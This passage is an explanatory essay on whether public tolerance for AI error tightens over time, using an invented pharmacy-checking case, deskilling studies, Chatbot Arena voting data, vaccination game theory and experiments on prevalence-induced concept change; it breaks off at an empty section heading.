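# Shifting baselines and public tolerance for AI error

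## What it means for tolerance of AI error to fall

Tolerance for error is the highest rate or severity of error that people, courts or regulators accept from a system before they reject it or restrict its use. Changes in this tolerance matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems are taking over work in which people also make mistakes, such as reading scans, grading exams and driving. A system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced prevents harm, but people can identify only the victims of its remaining mistakes. Over the years, this difference might lower tolerance until people reject a machine that protects them. Tolerance might also fall for a good reason, because a safer machine has become available.

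### An invented case

Suppose that the pharmacists of some country check every prescription by hand for dangerous combinations of drugs, and that 400 serious errors a year slip past them. An AI system takes over the checking and lets 100 through. (All the figures in this case are made up.)

The system's counterfactual benefit, the harm it prevents, is 300 errors a year. Over twenty years it prevents 6,000 errors and lets 2,000 through. Reporters can find the patients affected by those 2,000 errors, and some of them sue. Nobody can identify the 6,000 patients who got the right pills because of the system. By then most patients and the younger pharmacists have no memory of pharmacists checking by hand. They see a computer behind 100 poisonings a year, and they tell pollsters they would accept 50.

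The government listens and switches the system off. Pharmacists go back to checking by hand, and errors climb back towards 400 a year. They may stay below 400 if packaging and labels have improved in the meantime. They may also rise higher, perhaps to 500, because some pharmacists have not checked by hand for twenty years and younger ones never have. In that case, a decision people made because 100 errors seemed too many leads to 400 more every year.

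The right choice changes if, in year twenty, a second company offers a system that lets through only 40 errors a year. The public's limit is still 50 and the old system still makes 100 errors, but replacing it is now plainly right because the swap prevents 60 errors a year. Whether the limit of 50 is sensible therefore depends on what would replace the old system.

The old system's benefit can also shrink when there is no competing system. If regulators took most of the dangerous drugs off the market, pharmacists working by hand might let only 120 errors through a year. If the system still made 100, because its mistakes came from garbled prescriptions, it would prevent only 20, and people could fairly ask whether it was worth keeping.

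The effect of a limit also depends on how people use it. Demanding that the manufacturer meet a limit of 50 errors while the system stays in use harms no patient and may reduce errors. If people instead refuse to use any system until it meets the limit, there are 300 or 400 extra errors a year in the meantime.

### Whether the skill comes back

The figure of 500 rests on the idea that people lose a skill once a machine does the work for them. Doctors have tested this in colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one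 adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was the only direct evidence of skill loss found in the search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections that critics have raised to the study: the patients in the two periods differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The difference in patients probably does not explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected yield, but more of them were men, which raises it, and the drop remained after adjustment for both. The steady count of advanced adenomas is harder to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

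Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the software, and afterwards were no better or worse than before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. This is the better design for the question, though the experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and so may never have relied on it.

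Both studies covered far less than twenty years, and the doctors in both had first learned to work unaided. In the pharmacy, retirements would cause the larger loss. According to *AI Debris* (2026), organisations that remove an AI system often expect the old capability to return naturally, but may then lack skilled staff and undocumented know-how. The figure of 500 is a guess and could be too low.

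### What people compare a system with

A baseline is the level of performance or harm that people use to judge a system. For the pharmacy, the baseline could be the pharmacists' 400 errors, the 100 that everyone has got used to, the rival's 40, or zero. If the pharmacists' errors were counted in the same way as the machine's, the 400 is also a human benchmark, which is a measured error rate for people doing the same task under comparable conditions.

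People often choose a baseline other than the average person. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, writes that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists wanted a diagnostic system to err no more often than the best dermatologist. People also don't necessarily know how often machines err. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, which surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about tasks such as credit scoring, reports that people guess too low and "accept even fewer" errors. Pharmacy customers who ask for 50 may well believe that the system makes 70.

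The count of errors can also change when the standard for judging them does. *One note in three* (2026) counted the errors made by three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. If inspectors of the pharmacy system began to count milder mistakes as serious, its 100 errors might become 150, and to outsiders the system would seem to be getting worse.

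### Three claims

Complaints that people expect too much of AI tend to mix three claims. The double-standard claim is that people today accept fewer errors from AI than from other people. The tightening claim is that the number they accept from AI falls over time. The forgetting claim is that this number falls because people no longer see the harm that the system prevents. The forgetting claim can be true only if the tightening claim is, but a double standard can exist from the start and never get stricter.

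One way to test for a double standard is to ask people how many errors they would accept from a person and from a machine doing the same task. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) did this in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, at a Copenhagen hospital where a new program for diagnosing knee arthritis had just got its first patient wrong. The 44 staff in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from colleagues and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests against experts, people had erred in 10 to 14% of cases and the program in 13%. The staff would therefore accept about as many errors as people made, but only roughly half as many as the program made. This was a quick phone poll in one department, and it always asked about people first.

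The claim would be weaker if people set equal error limits for AI and humans, or if they let a machine's mistakes pass when they would have corrected a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they attributed sometimes to a person and sometimes to AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, and according to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from AI. This is compatible with the Copenhagen result, because the hospital staff said how much error they would accept, whereas the teachers first had to notice a mistake.

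Holding AI to a stricter standard than people can be reasonable rather than prejudiced. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study from Sweden, women forgave a radiologist's missed cancer much more readily than a machine's, because they saw error as human and expected technology to work. Two of them added that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a machine errs systematically. That is a fair reason to demand more of a machine even if its average error rate is no worse.

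The size of today's gap between the two limits is no evidence that either is moving. To show that, researchers must ask people the same question at intervals or have them judge a system that has not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) takes the second approach with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and then choose the better answer, call a tie or declare both bad. The paper uses 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, and overall it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Controlling for question type and difficulty barely changed the trend.

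The verdicts became harsher. If they had stayed the same or become milder, that would have refuted the claim that people's standards are tightening in this setting. Still, disliking a chatbot's answer is different from banning a system that injures people, and the voters were volunteers interested in comparing AI, who may not represent the public.

The claim that people tolerate less AI error because they have forgotten the earlier harm needs more specific evidence. Tolerance would have to fall while no better system was available and the existing one still prevented as much harm as before. It should fall most among people who never saw the earlier harm, and rise when they see the figures for it. If tolerance falls mainly when better systems appear, or falls just as much among people who remember the harm, forgetting is a poor explanation.

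By that test, the Arena votes are mostly evidence against forgetting. The models improved so fast that an average one from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, and voters seem to have raised their standards to match. Newcomers were stricter the later they joined, as one would expect if each group takes the AI of its own day as normal. But returning voters also became stricter, by 1.90 percentage points a month, even though they had seen the earlier models themselves. Chen and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the models' progress from other influences that grew over the same months. In any case, the memory at stake was of weaker AI, not of human error.

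People can also overlook a harm they haven't forgotten. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) recalls a December power cut in San Francisco that stranded driverless taxis run by Waymo, whose cars by its own figures crash far less often than human drivers. The stalled cars made the news, but the roughly 115 American deaths on an average day in crashes with human drivers did not. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people compare the machine with an ideal driver because nearly every driver believes they are better than average. No technology has prevented those 115 deaths, and everyone knows that cars kill, but people are used to it. Habit of this kind would make people judge machines more strictly than human drivers from the first day, and that standard would not tighten afterwards.

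### From fisheries to AI

In its general sense, a shifting baseline is a change over time in what people take as normal, usually because they no longer remember the earlier state. In *Design With Nature* (1969), the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared the modern landscape with the one ancient people lived in. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the problem in a 1995 note, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that experts judged a fish stock against its size at the start of their own careers, when earlier fishing had already depleted it. Each generation took a sea with fewer fish as normal and so underrated the total loss.

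Forgetting the earlier baseline would have the opposite effect with AI error. Pauly's fish grew scarcer, so an observer who forgets how many there were accepts too much loss. In the pharmacy it was errors that grew scarcer, so forgetting the earlier number makes an observer tolerate too few. The old baseline also matters for a different reason. A fisheries manager might want to restore the old fish stocks, whereas the 400 errors matter only because they are roughly what the country would get if it removed the system.

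A standard can change in three ways or stay where it is. Tightening through forgetting happens because people no longer see or remember the harm that the system prevents, as in the pharmacy with no rival on the market. Warranted tightening happens because a safer alternative exists or the system's remaining benefit has shrunk, as with the rival's 40 errors or the withdrawn drugs. In loosening through familiarity, people accept more error from a system as they get used to it.

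Loosening is the closest parallel to Pauly's fisheries, and something similar can happen when AI developers assess danger. They often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. If they use the second baseline, each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk climbs. In the pharmacy example, suppose the manufacturer may let errors rise by 10% with each update because that seems a small increase. Then 100 errors become 259 after ten updates and 418 after fifteen, which is more than the pharmacists ever made.

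Forgetting is the hardest of these courses to observe for AI, because people have had time to forget human performance in only a few of its uses. In the invented case, this took twenty years. The Arena votes span only fifteen months, teachers still grade, the Copenhagen radiology department still reads X-rays, and people still drive. So evidence on forgetting has to come from older technologies, such as vaccines, flight automation, and medical devices, none of which is an exact match. A vaccine prevents a disease, whereas the pharmacy system replaced people at work. Autopilot took over work from pilots but left them in the cockpit.

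## Why a safety standard might tighten, hold or loosen

The most developed theory of why people refuse effective protection concerns vaccination. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) treats vaccination as a game in which each parent's best choice depends on what other parents do. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have other theories of how people set limits on risk, some of which predict that a standard will hold or loosen.

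### A parent's choice

The parent in the model cares only about their own child. They vaccinate if the vaccine's risk of harm is smaller than the chance of infection multiplied by the disease's risk of harm to a child who catches it.

Suppose the vaccine seriously harms 1 child in 1,000,000 and the disease harms 1 in 1,000 of those who catch it. If the chance of infection is 1 in 1,000, the two risks are equal and the parent is indifferent. If the chance of infection is 1 in 100, an unvaccinated child's risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times the vaccine's, and the parent vaccinates. If the chance of infection is 1 in 10,000, an unvaccinated child's risk is 1 in 10 million, and the parent refuses.

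A child's chance of infection depends on how many other parents vaccinate. *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (Balabanova and Duong, 2024) builds on the same game and assumes that this chance falls as coverage rises, reaching zero past some threshold. Gavi's *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices that fuel outbreaks* puts the threshold for measles at about 95%. Above the threshold, vaccinating is riskier for an individual child than not vaccinating, even if the vaccine's risk is tiny.

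The standard equations for a disease at a steady level show how far coverage would fall. If p is the share of children vaccinated and R is the number of people one case would infect in a population without immunity, the chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease is 1 − 1/(R(1 − p)). With R = 20, which gives the 95% threshold, that chance is one half at 90% coverage, one in six at 94% and 1 in 1,000 at 94.995%. Coverage settles at 94.995% because no parent can do better for their own child by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

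In a country with a million births a year, that is 50 fewer vaccinated children than the 950,000 needed to stop the disease. The same equations imply that each refusal beyond the threshold leads to one more infection a year. The refusing parent spares their child a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. The extra infection carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious harm, and nearly all of that risk falls on other unvaccinated children, some of them too young or too ill for the vaccine. Refusal is therefore rational for the parent, but the risk it creates for society is about a thousand times the risk it spares the child.

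If parents judge both risks correctly, however, the total damage is only about 50 infections a year and one serious injury every twenty years. Greater damage requires a large misjudgement. If a rumour convinces parents that the vaccine harms 1 child in 2,000, coverage settles at 90%, and the disease infects 50,000 children a year and seriously harms 50. The same damage can occur if parents forget how dangerous the disease is. Parents who have never seen it might believe that it harms only 1 in 500,000 of those who catch it. They would then again think the vaccine half as risky as the disease, and coverage would again fall to 90%.

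Gavi's article presents falling vaccination as a predictable result of badly aligned incentives, not just of misinformation. It cites a Texas county where coverage fell from 96% to 81% in five years. In the steady-state equations, coverage would settle at 81% only if parents thought the vaccine about three quarters as dangerous as measles. Well-informed self-interest is therefore not enough to explain that level, but short-sighted self-interest might be. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning*, assumed that parents judge the chance of infection from the number of current cases. When there are no cases, they see no risk, however many children are unprotected. On this assumption, vaccine scares could become more common as a disease nears eradication.

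### Falling tolerance without forgetting

*Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* (Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball, 2010) simulates the first years of a vaccination programme against a disease like measles. Children born in different years face different risks, because earlier vaccination choices have changed how much disease is around. In all eight scenarios, every child in the first year's group gets the vaccine. Within two to five years, later groups begin to free-ride, relying on the immunity of others. The first groups generally tolerate a vaccine risk of 1 in 1,000 or more, but tolerance drops sharply at some point within the first five groups.

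The parents in this simulation know the risks perfectly and forget nothing. Their tolerance for side effects falls because the vaccine now does less for their own children. Where the disease is dangerous, a more effective vaccine even lowers tolerance in most groups, because it removes more of the disease. The tightening is warranted from a parent's point of view, since the remaining benefit has shrunk, but it is a mistake for society, because the benefit stays small only while other parents keep vaccinating.

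Bauch and colleagues warn that models that assume perfectly rational people tend to predict more erratic behaviour than anyone observes. Real free-riding also seems milder than the model predicts. In a laboratory experiment in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, players were 19 percentage points less likely to vaccinate when everyone else had done so in the previous round than when nobody had. Parents in the model would have switched from always vaccinating to never vaccinating.

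The severity of the disease matters too. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, point out that people should lose the motive to vaccinate even against smallpox once they think their chance of infection is small enough. But *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* notes that Ebola kills about half of those it infects, which makes the cost of a vaccine tiny by comparison. Voluntary coverage would then fall only just short of the threshold.

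People also differ in how much the disease would hurt them and in how much they care about others. In Amann and Alyousuf's *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?* (2026), purely selfish people leave a share √k of the population unvaccinated, where k is the cost of vaccination divided by the expected loss to the most vulnerable person if nobody vaccinated. The best share for society is √(2k/3), about 18% smaller. If k is 0.04, the two shares are 20% and 16%. Concern for family and colleagues narrows this gap, and very strong concern can push vaccination past the point where it is worth its cost.

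### What carries over to AI

Most of the free-riding argument does not apply to AI. A country that stops vaccinating still has millions of immune people, so the disease may take years to return, and people who refuse the vaccine benefit from that immunity in the meantime. An AI system protects people only while it is running. If the government in the invented pharmacy case switches off its prescription checker, the pharmacists' errors come back the next day.

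One patient's use of the checker doesn't protect the next patient, so each person's benefit stays the same however many others use it. A well-informed, selfish patient therefore has no more reason to refuse in year twenty than in year one. If patients do turn against an unchanged system when nothing better exists, the more likely explanation is that they misjudge what would replace it, as parents in the vaccine model do when they underrate the disease. This is the part of that model that applies to AI.

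A robotaxi is more like a vaccine because it also protects people outside the car. Suppose that over some distance human drivers seriously injure two passengers and four other people, and that robotaxis halve both numbers. A passenger deciding whether to pay a higher fare counts the one passenger injury prevented but may ignore the two prevented outside the car, so too few people will choose robotaxis. As robotaxis multiply, safer traffic may shrink the passenger's own benefit but won't eliminate it, because a passenger is still safer in a carefully driven car.

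Pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing the road with robotaxis, so their tolerance affects safety standards through elections, lawsuits and regulators rather than individual purchases. A hospital or regulator deciding for everyone can at least compare total errors, while an individual parent in the vaccination game has no reason to do so.

### Losses and the current state

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) argue in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* that people's choices depend on a reference level, often the status quo, a pattern called reference dependence. They also argue that losses from that level weigh more than gains.

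When the prescription checker is introduced, the reference level is the pharmacists' 400 errors a year, so the system's 100 look like a gain of 300. Twenty years later the reference level is 100, so the system gets no credit for matching it, and any increase counts as a loss. If losses count twice as much as gains, a year with 130 errors feels like a loss of 60, and a year with 70 feels like a gain of 30. People are dissatisfied after those two years, even though the system averaged its usual 100 errors.

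But reference dependence also gives people a reason to keep the system. Going back to 400 errors would mean 300 more, a loss that feels like 600, so people who know this should strongly oppose switching the system off. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, connect loss aversion with a general preference for the current state. Some psychologists think plain inertia explains the same behaviour, which would also favour the installed system.

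So moving the reference level from 400 to 100 does not by itself lead people to reject the system. They must also either believe that the error rate would stay low without it, which is tightening through forgetting, or judge it against zero errors, which they may do from the day it arrives. People might also start counting milder lapses as errors once serious ones become rare. Psychologists have tested this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in the laboratory.

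### Victims with names

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that strangers would post money for a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation, but few people would give to prevent a decline in hospital facilities that would cause slightly more deaths. The girl is an identified victim, and the people who would die because of the worse hospitals are statistical victims. The patients whom the checker saves are harder to sympathise with than either, because nobody learns who they were.

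Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, examined four possible reasons why people respond more strongly to identified victims than to statistical ones. First, people know vivid details about identified victims. Second, those victims will certainly die without help, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. Third, people judge identified victims' cases after something has gone wrong, when it is natural to look for someone to blame. Fourth, help could save a larger share of the group at risk when the victims are identified. If 120 people die in an air crash, they are 120 among millions of flyers that year, but 120 out of 120 on that aeroplane.

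In two studies, people rated how important it was to prevent the harm in scenarios with and without each feature. The share of the group harmed mattered most. This suggests that clustered machine errors will cause more outrage than the same number of scattered human errors. If a faulty update to the checker harms 30 patients of one clinic in a night, the public will see a disaster at that clinic, whereas 30 slips by 30 pharmacists over a year would probably never make the news. The Swedish women who worried that a machine errs systematically had recognized part of this problem.

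Whether the extra weight is defensible depends on its cause. Jenni and Loewenstein think it is unreasonable to favour victims just because the media have made them familiar. They see a better case for considering how a risk is distributed, though it probably makes no sense to prioritise a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population over one that kills a tenth of everybody.

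*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) shows how knowing who bears a risk can change a calculation even when the number of expected deaths stays the same. Suppose two people each have $100,000 and a 90% chance of surviving, and money is worthless to the dead. A project lowers their survival chance by 30 percentage points on average. If neither knows who is in more danger, each needs $50,000 to accept it. If both know that one of them bears the whole 60 points, that person needs $200,000 and the other nothing, an average of $100,000. A project that brings benefits of $70,000 per person would therefore pass a benefit-cost test in the first case but not in the second. These risks are unrealistically large, but the same logic makes it more expensive to compensate people for an AI system whose errors fall on one known group.

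Hammitt and Treich nevertheless find that benefit-cost analysis does not systematically favour identified lives. The result depends on how the analyst frames the question. When people pay for a project that reduces risk, knowing more about who will benefit lowers its measured value. They offer political explanations for the public's preference for identified lives, including empathy for known victims and lobbying by small groups with a lot at stake.

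Blame may add to the effect. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), Small and Loewenstein list loss aversion as another possible cause. It would favour identified victims if people see saving them as avoiding a loss and saving statistical victims as a gain.

The identifiable victim effect does not require a standard to tighten over time. People harmed by pharmacists' errors were also identifiable, and in the system's first years the public can compare them with the people harmed by the machine. The imbalance grows only as people forget the older victims and new ones keep appearing. Without forgetting, the effect predicts a standard that is strict from the start and tightens sharply after publicised cases.

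### Richer people buy more safety

Economists expect the demand for safety to rise with income. In the standard model that Hammitt and Treich set out, a person weighs how useful money would be to them alive against how useful it would be as a bequest. In the simple version used above, where money has no value after death, the amount a person will pay for a small cut in risk is proportional to their wealth. Somebody with $500,000 and nearly certain survival would pay about $50 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and somebody with $1 million would pay about $100. An extra dollar also usually matters less to a richer person, so spending on safety is less of a sacrifice.

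If incomes grow by 2% a year, people are 49% richer after twenty years. Suppose that in year one they would have paid $100,000 to prevent one prescription error, and that the manufacturer could have prevented it for $140,000. The improvement wasn't worth buying then, but it is by year twenty, when they would pay about $149,000, even though the system and its technology have not changed. They have the same reason to pay for fewer human errors, so this theory predicts that standards will slowly tighten for all risks, with no special strictness towards machines. It also doesn't support switching the system off, since richer people have even more reason to avoid the 300 extra errors that would cause.

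### The best case for a stricter standard

The strictest limit that can justify withdrawing a system is the error rate of the best available replacement. In the pharmacy, that limit is 400 errors a year until the rival's checker arrives, and 40 afterwards. Keeping the limit at 400 after that would mean accepting 60 avoidable errors a year. Engineers apply a similar idea when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

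There are other good reasons to lower a limit as a system ages. Faults that nobody could have foreseen in the first year are on record by the tenth, and a manufacturer can often correct them in every copy at once, whereas a hospital cannot retrain all its staff that way. Early ignorance is also easier to accept when the harm at stake is large. Bauch and colleagues reach this conclusion about vaccines. Early groups tolerate more uncertainty about side effects, so it may be rational to collect more of the safety data after launch, though regulators may then need a large study before tolerance drops.

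A rival system that has only been promised is not yet a replacement. Its figure of 40 errors must come from ordinary pharmacies and be counted the same way, or the comparison means little. Switching may also cause errors. If the changeover causes 30 extra errors, the lower error rate would make up for them within that year, but 300 would take five years to make up.

The same reasoning can justify a looser limit. If pharmacists lose their skill and would now make 500 errors by hand, the system could make more errors than they used to and still make fewer than they would now. This uncomfortable result suggests that a country should pay to keep some pharmacists in practice, because without a good fallback it has little power to demand improvement.

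### How tolerance can grow

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that historical accident rates show what risks society accepts. He reasoned that people had reached a rough balance between a technology's benefits and dangers through long trial and error. He counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station and used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear plants. He also concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those others impose on them. By that rule, a robotaxi's passengers should tolerate far more risk than the pedestrians around it.

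Starr's method tends to hold a standard at the level people have already lived with. Its weakness is that people may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it or had no choice. If an operator lets errors gradually increase without public protest, the method would count the new level as accepted. Researchers can instead ask people directly through psychometric surveys, which Otway and Cohen (1975) mention in *Revealed Preferences*, their comments on Starr's results.

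The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had experts, students and members of two civic clubs rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether a risk was familiar and whether people dreaded it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities, including being unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic. If unfamiliarity makes a risk seem worse, years of ordinary use should make people more tolerant, which is loosening through familiarity. Dread may not fade in the same way. A prescription checker might become unremarkable while people remain afraid of a machine that could kill hundreds at once. The prediction that tolerance grows with use is an inference, because the study compared different technologies at one time and did not follow any of them as people got used to it.

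Loosening is better documented inside organisations. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-ring seals of a booster rocket. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, but it launched at 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct in the records but found that NASA had followed its procedures. She called this kind of loosening the normalisation of deviance.

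Engineers repeatedly noticed signs of danger in the space shuttle's seals. Each time, officials acknowledged the problem, the engineers reviewed the evidence, and officials formally accepted the risk and launched. Each review took the result of the previous one as its standard. The shuttle kept coming back, so damage that would have alarmed people in 1977 had become normal by 1986. Vaughan's book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, describes a shared view that allowed engineers and managers "to carry on as if nothing was wrong". PSNet's note on *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) compares this habit with status quo bias. A manufacturer makes the same mistake if it lets a pharmacy AI's errors rise by 10% with every update.

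Normalisation of deviance is an organisational phenomenon, as Vaughan explains in the magazine Astronomy, so it is a poor guide to public opinion. NASA's staff repeatedly saw damaged seals without a disaster and came to regard the damage as safe. The public sees few near misses and hears mainly about accidents. An AI developer could therefore grow more relaxed about a fault while its customers become less forgiving, and a single accident would then reveal both changes.

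The theories predict the following for a system that has been in use for many years.

| Theory | Public opinion | Use | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested choice (Bauch and Earn) | Tolerance falls as the disease becomes rare, even among people who remember it | Falls, and recovers slowly after the disease returns | Needs subsidies or mandates to keep use up |
| Tightening through forgetting | Tolerance falls most among people who never saw the earlier harm | Falls although nothing better exists | Limits drop below what any replacement can achieve |
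| Reference dependence | Little credit for steady protection, anger at any worsening | Holds | Forbids worsening |
| Identified victims | Strict from the start, harsher after clustered errors | Dips after publicised cases | Tightens in jumps |
| Rising income | Tolerance falls slowly for human and machine error alike | Moves to safer, dearer systems | Tightens gradually for everyone |
| Safer alternative | Tolerance falls when the alternative arrives | Moves to the alternative | Follows the best available system |
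| Historical acceptance (Starr) | Holds at the level people have lived with | Holds | Copies past accident rates |
| Familiarity and dread (Slovic) | Loosens for ordinary uses, stays strict for dreaded ones | Grows in ordinary uses | Stays strictest where dread is high |
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | Unaware of the fault until an accident | Operators accept worsening faults | Lax, then suddenly strict |

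## Experiments on rare problems, machine errors and reminders of human error

Prevalence-induced concept change is the widening of a problem's definition as clear cases become rare. It could push a system over a fixed error limit even if the system is not getting any worse. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments that produced this widening.

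### Blue dots and unethical proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, for half a second each. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and the students pressed a key to show whether they thought each dot was blue. For some students the mix of colours never changed. For the others, the researchers gradually cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, starting after the first 200 dots. Students in the unchanged group judged the last 200 dots just as they had judged the first 200. Students in the other group came to call some shades blue that they had earlier rejected.

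The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. They told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer. They asked some participants to be consistent, and asked others to be consistent and offered them money for it. They also cut the share of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually. The effect appeared every time. When they made blue dots more common, it reversed, and participants called fewer borderline dots blue.

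Judgements with more at stake changed in the same way. One group of participants saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see threats in neutral ones. Others acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies, which independent raters had already scored from very ethical to very unethical. When the researchers cut the share of unethical proposals, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start.

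Suppose the same thing happened to inspectors in the invented pharmacy case. Each year they review the pharmacists' 400 serious errors and 600 lapses of doubtful importance. They count one in ten of the doubtful lapses as errors, so they record 460 in total. The checker then cuts the serious errors to 100 and leaves the doubtful lapses at 600. If the inspectors now count three in ten of those, they record 280. Serious errors have fallen by 75%, but the recorded total has fallen by only 39%. If they counted six in ten, the total would stay at 460. Levari and colleagues suggest that institutions can fail to notice their own success for this reason.

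The reversed result suggests that if an operator let errors become common, reviewers might count fewer of the borderline ones, a loosening of standards through familiarity.

Widening a definition is sometimes sensible. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who starts to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, and contrast this with a police officer who starts to treat jaywalking as assault when violence is rare. For AI errors, the definition of a dangerous prescription should stay fixed, because one that could stop a patient's heart is equally dangerous however rare such prescriptions are. But the standard for a poor chatbot answer can reasonably depend on what other chatbots offer, which is one defence of the Chatbot Arena voters who became harsher as the models improved.

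Participants in these experiments changed their judgements even though they had seen many blue dots only a few minutes earlier and had no time to forget them. If the public's definition of an AI error widens in the same way, it should widen even among people who remember the earlier harm, whereas a fall in tolerance caused by forgetting should be strongest among people who never saw that harm.

Age complicates that comparison. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* found that older people's definitions shifted less than younger people's, for both colours and ethical judgements. In the paper's computational model, part of the difference comes from older people's tendency to repeat their previous answers. So if a survey found that older people tolerated more AI errors, they might be remembering how often humans used to err, or their definitions might have shifted less.

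### When people learn whether they were right

Work on airport security and cancer screening had long shown the opposite pattern. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, people missed a considerably larger share of guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. They became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference depended on whether people learned if their answers were correct. They tested 60 online workers on the coloured dots and analysed results from 51. Each worker did the task twice, once with a correction after every answer and once without. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the next 400. Without corrections, workers called more shades blue once blue dots were rare, as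 Levari's students had. With corrections, they called fewer shades blue. In both cases, their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, but there was a shift in how blue a dot had to be before they called it blue.

An invented example shows why feedback could have this effect. Suppose a worker answers "blue" to 90% of blue dots and 20% of purple ones. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, the worker answers "blue" 55 times, including for 10 purple dots, and misses 5 blue ones. If only 10 are blue, the worker answers "blue" 27 times, including for 18 purple dots, and misses 1 blue one. A worker who notices only how rarely they now answer "blue" may start to say it more often, but one who sees the corrections learns that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms and becomes stricter about what counts as blue.

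The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people who sorted shapes into rounded and bumpy ones. Feedback again made people more reluctant to identify the rare shape. People who started without feedback widened their definition of it, as before. Those who started with feedback did not widen it when the feedback stopped, and seemed to carry over their earlier caution. In the dot experiment, people had widened their definition in either order, so it is unclear how well earlier feedback prevents this.

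Some people who check AI systems learn the right answer. When software marks a growth during a colonoscopy, a laboratory can examine the tissue and establish whether it was an adenoma. These reviewers should become slow to flag rare errors and may overlook real ones. Others, such as reviewers of an AI scribe's notes, never learn the answer, because nobody can prove that a missing sentence was important. They are more likely to widen their definition of an error as the gross mistakes disappear. If these reviewers count more errors over time, that is therefore weak evidence that the scribe is getting worse, unless they also re-mark a sample of old notes and reach the same verdicts as before.

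Most members of the public hear about it when a machine misses a danger and a patient dies, but seldom when a person wrongly accuses a machine of an error. The workers in the experiment learned about both kinds of mistake. Hearing only about missed dangers would probably lead people to see more errors, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

### How general the effect is

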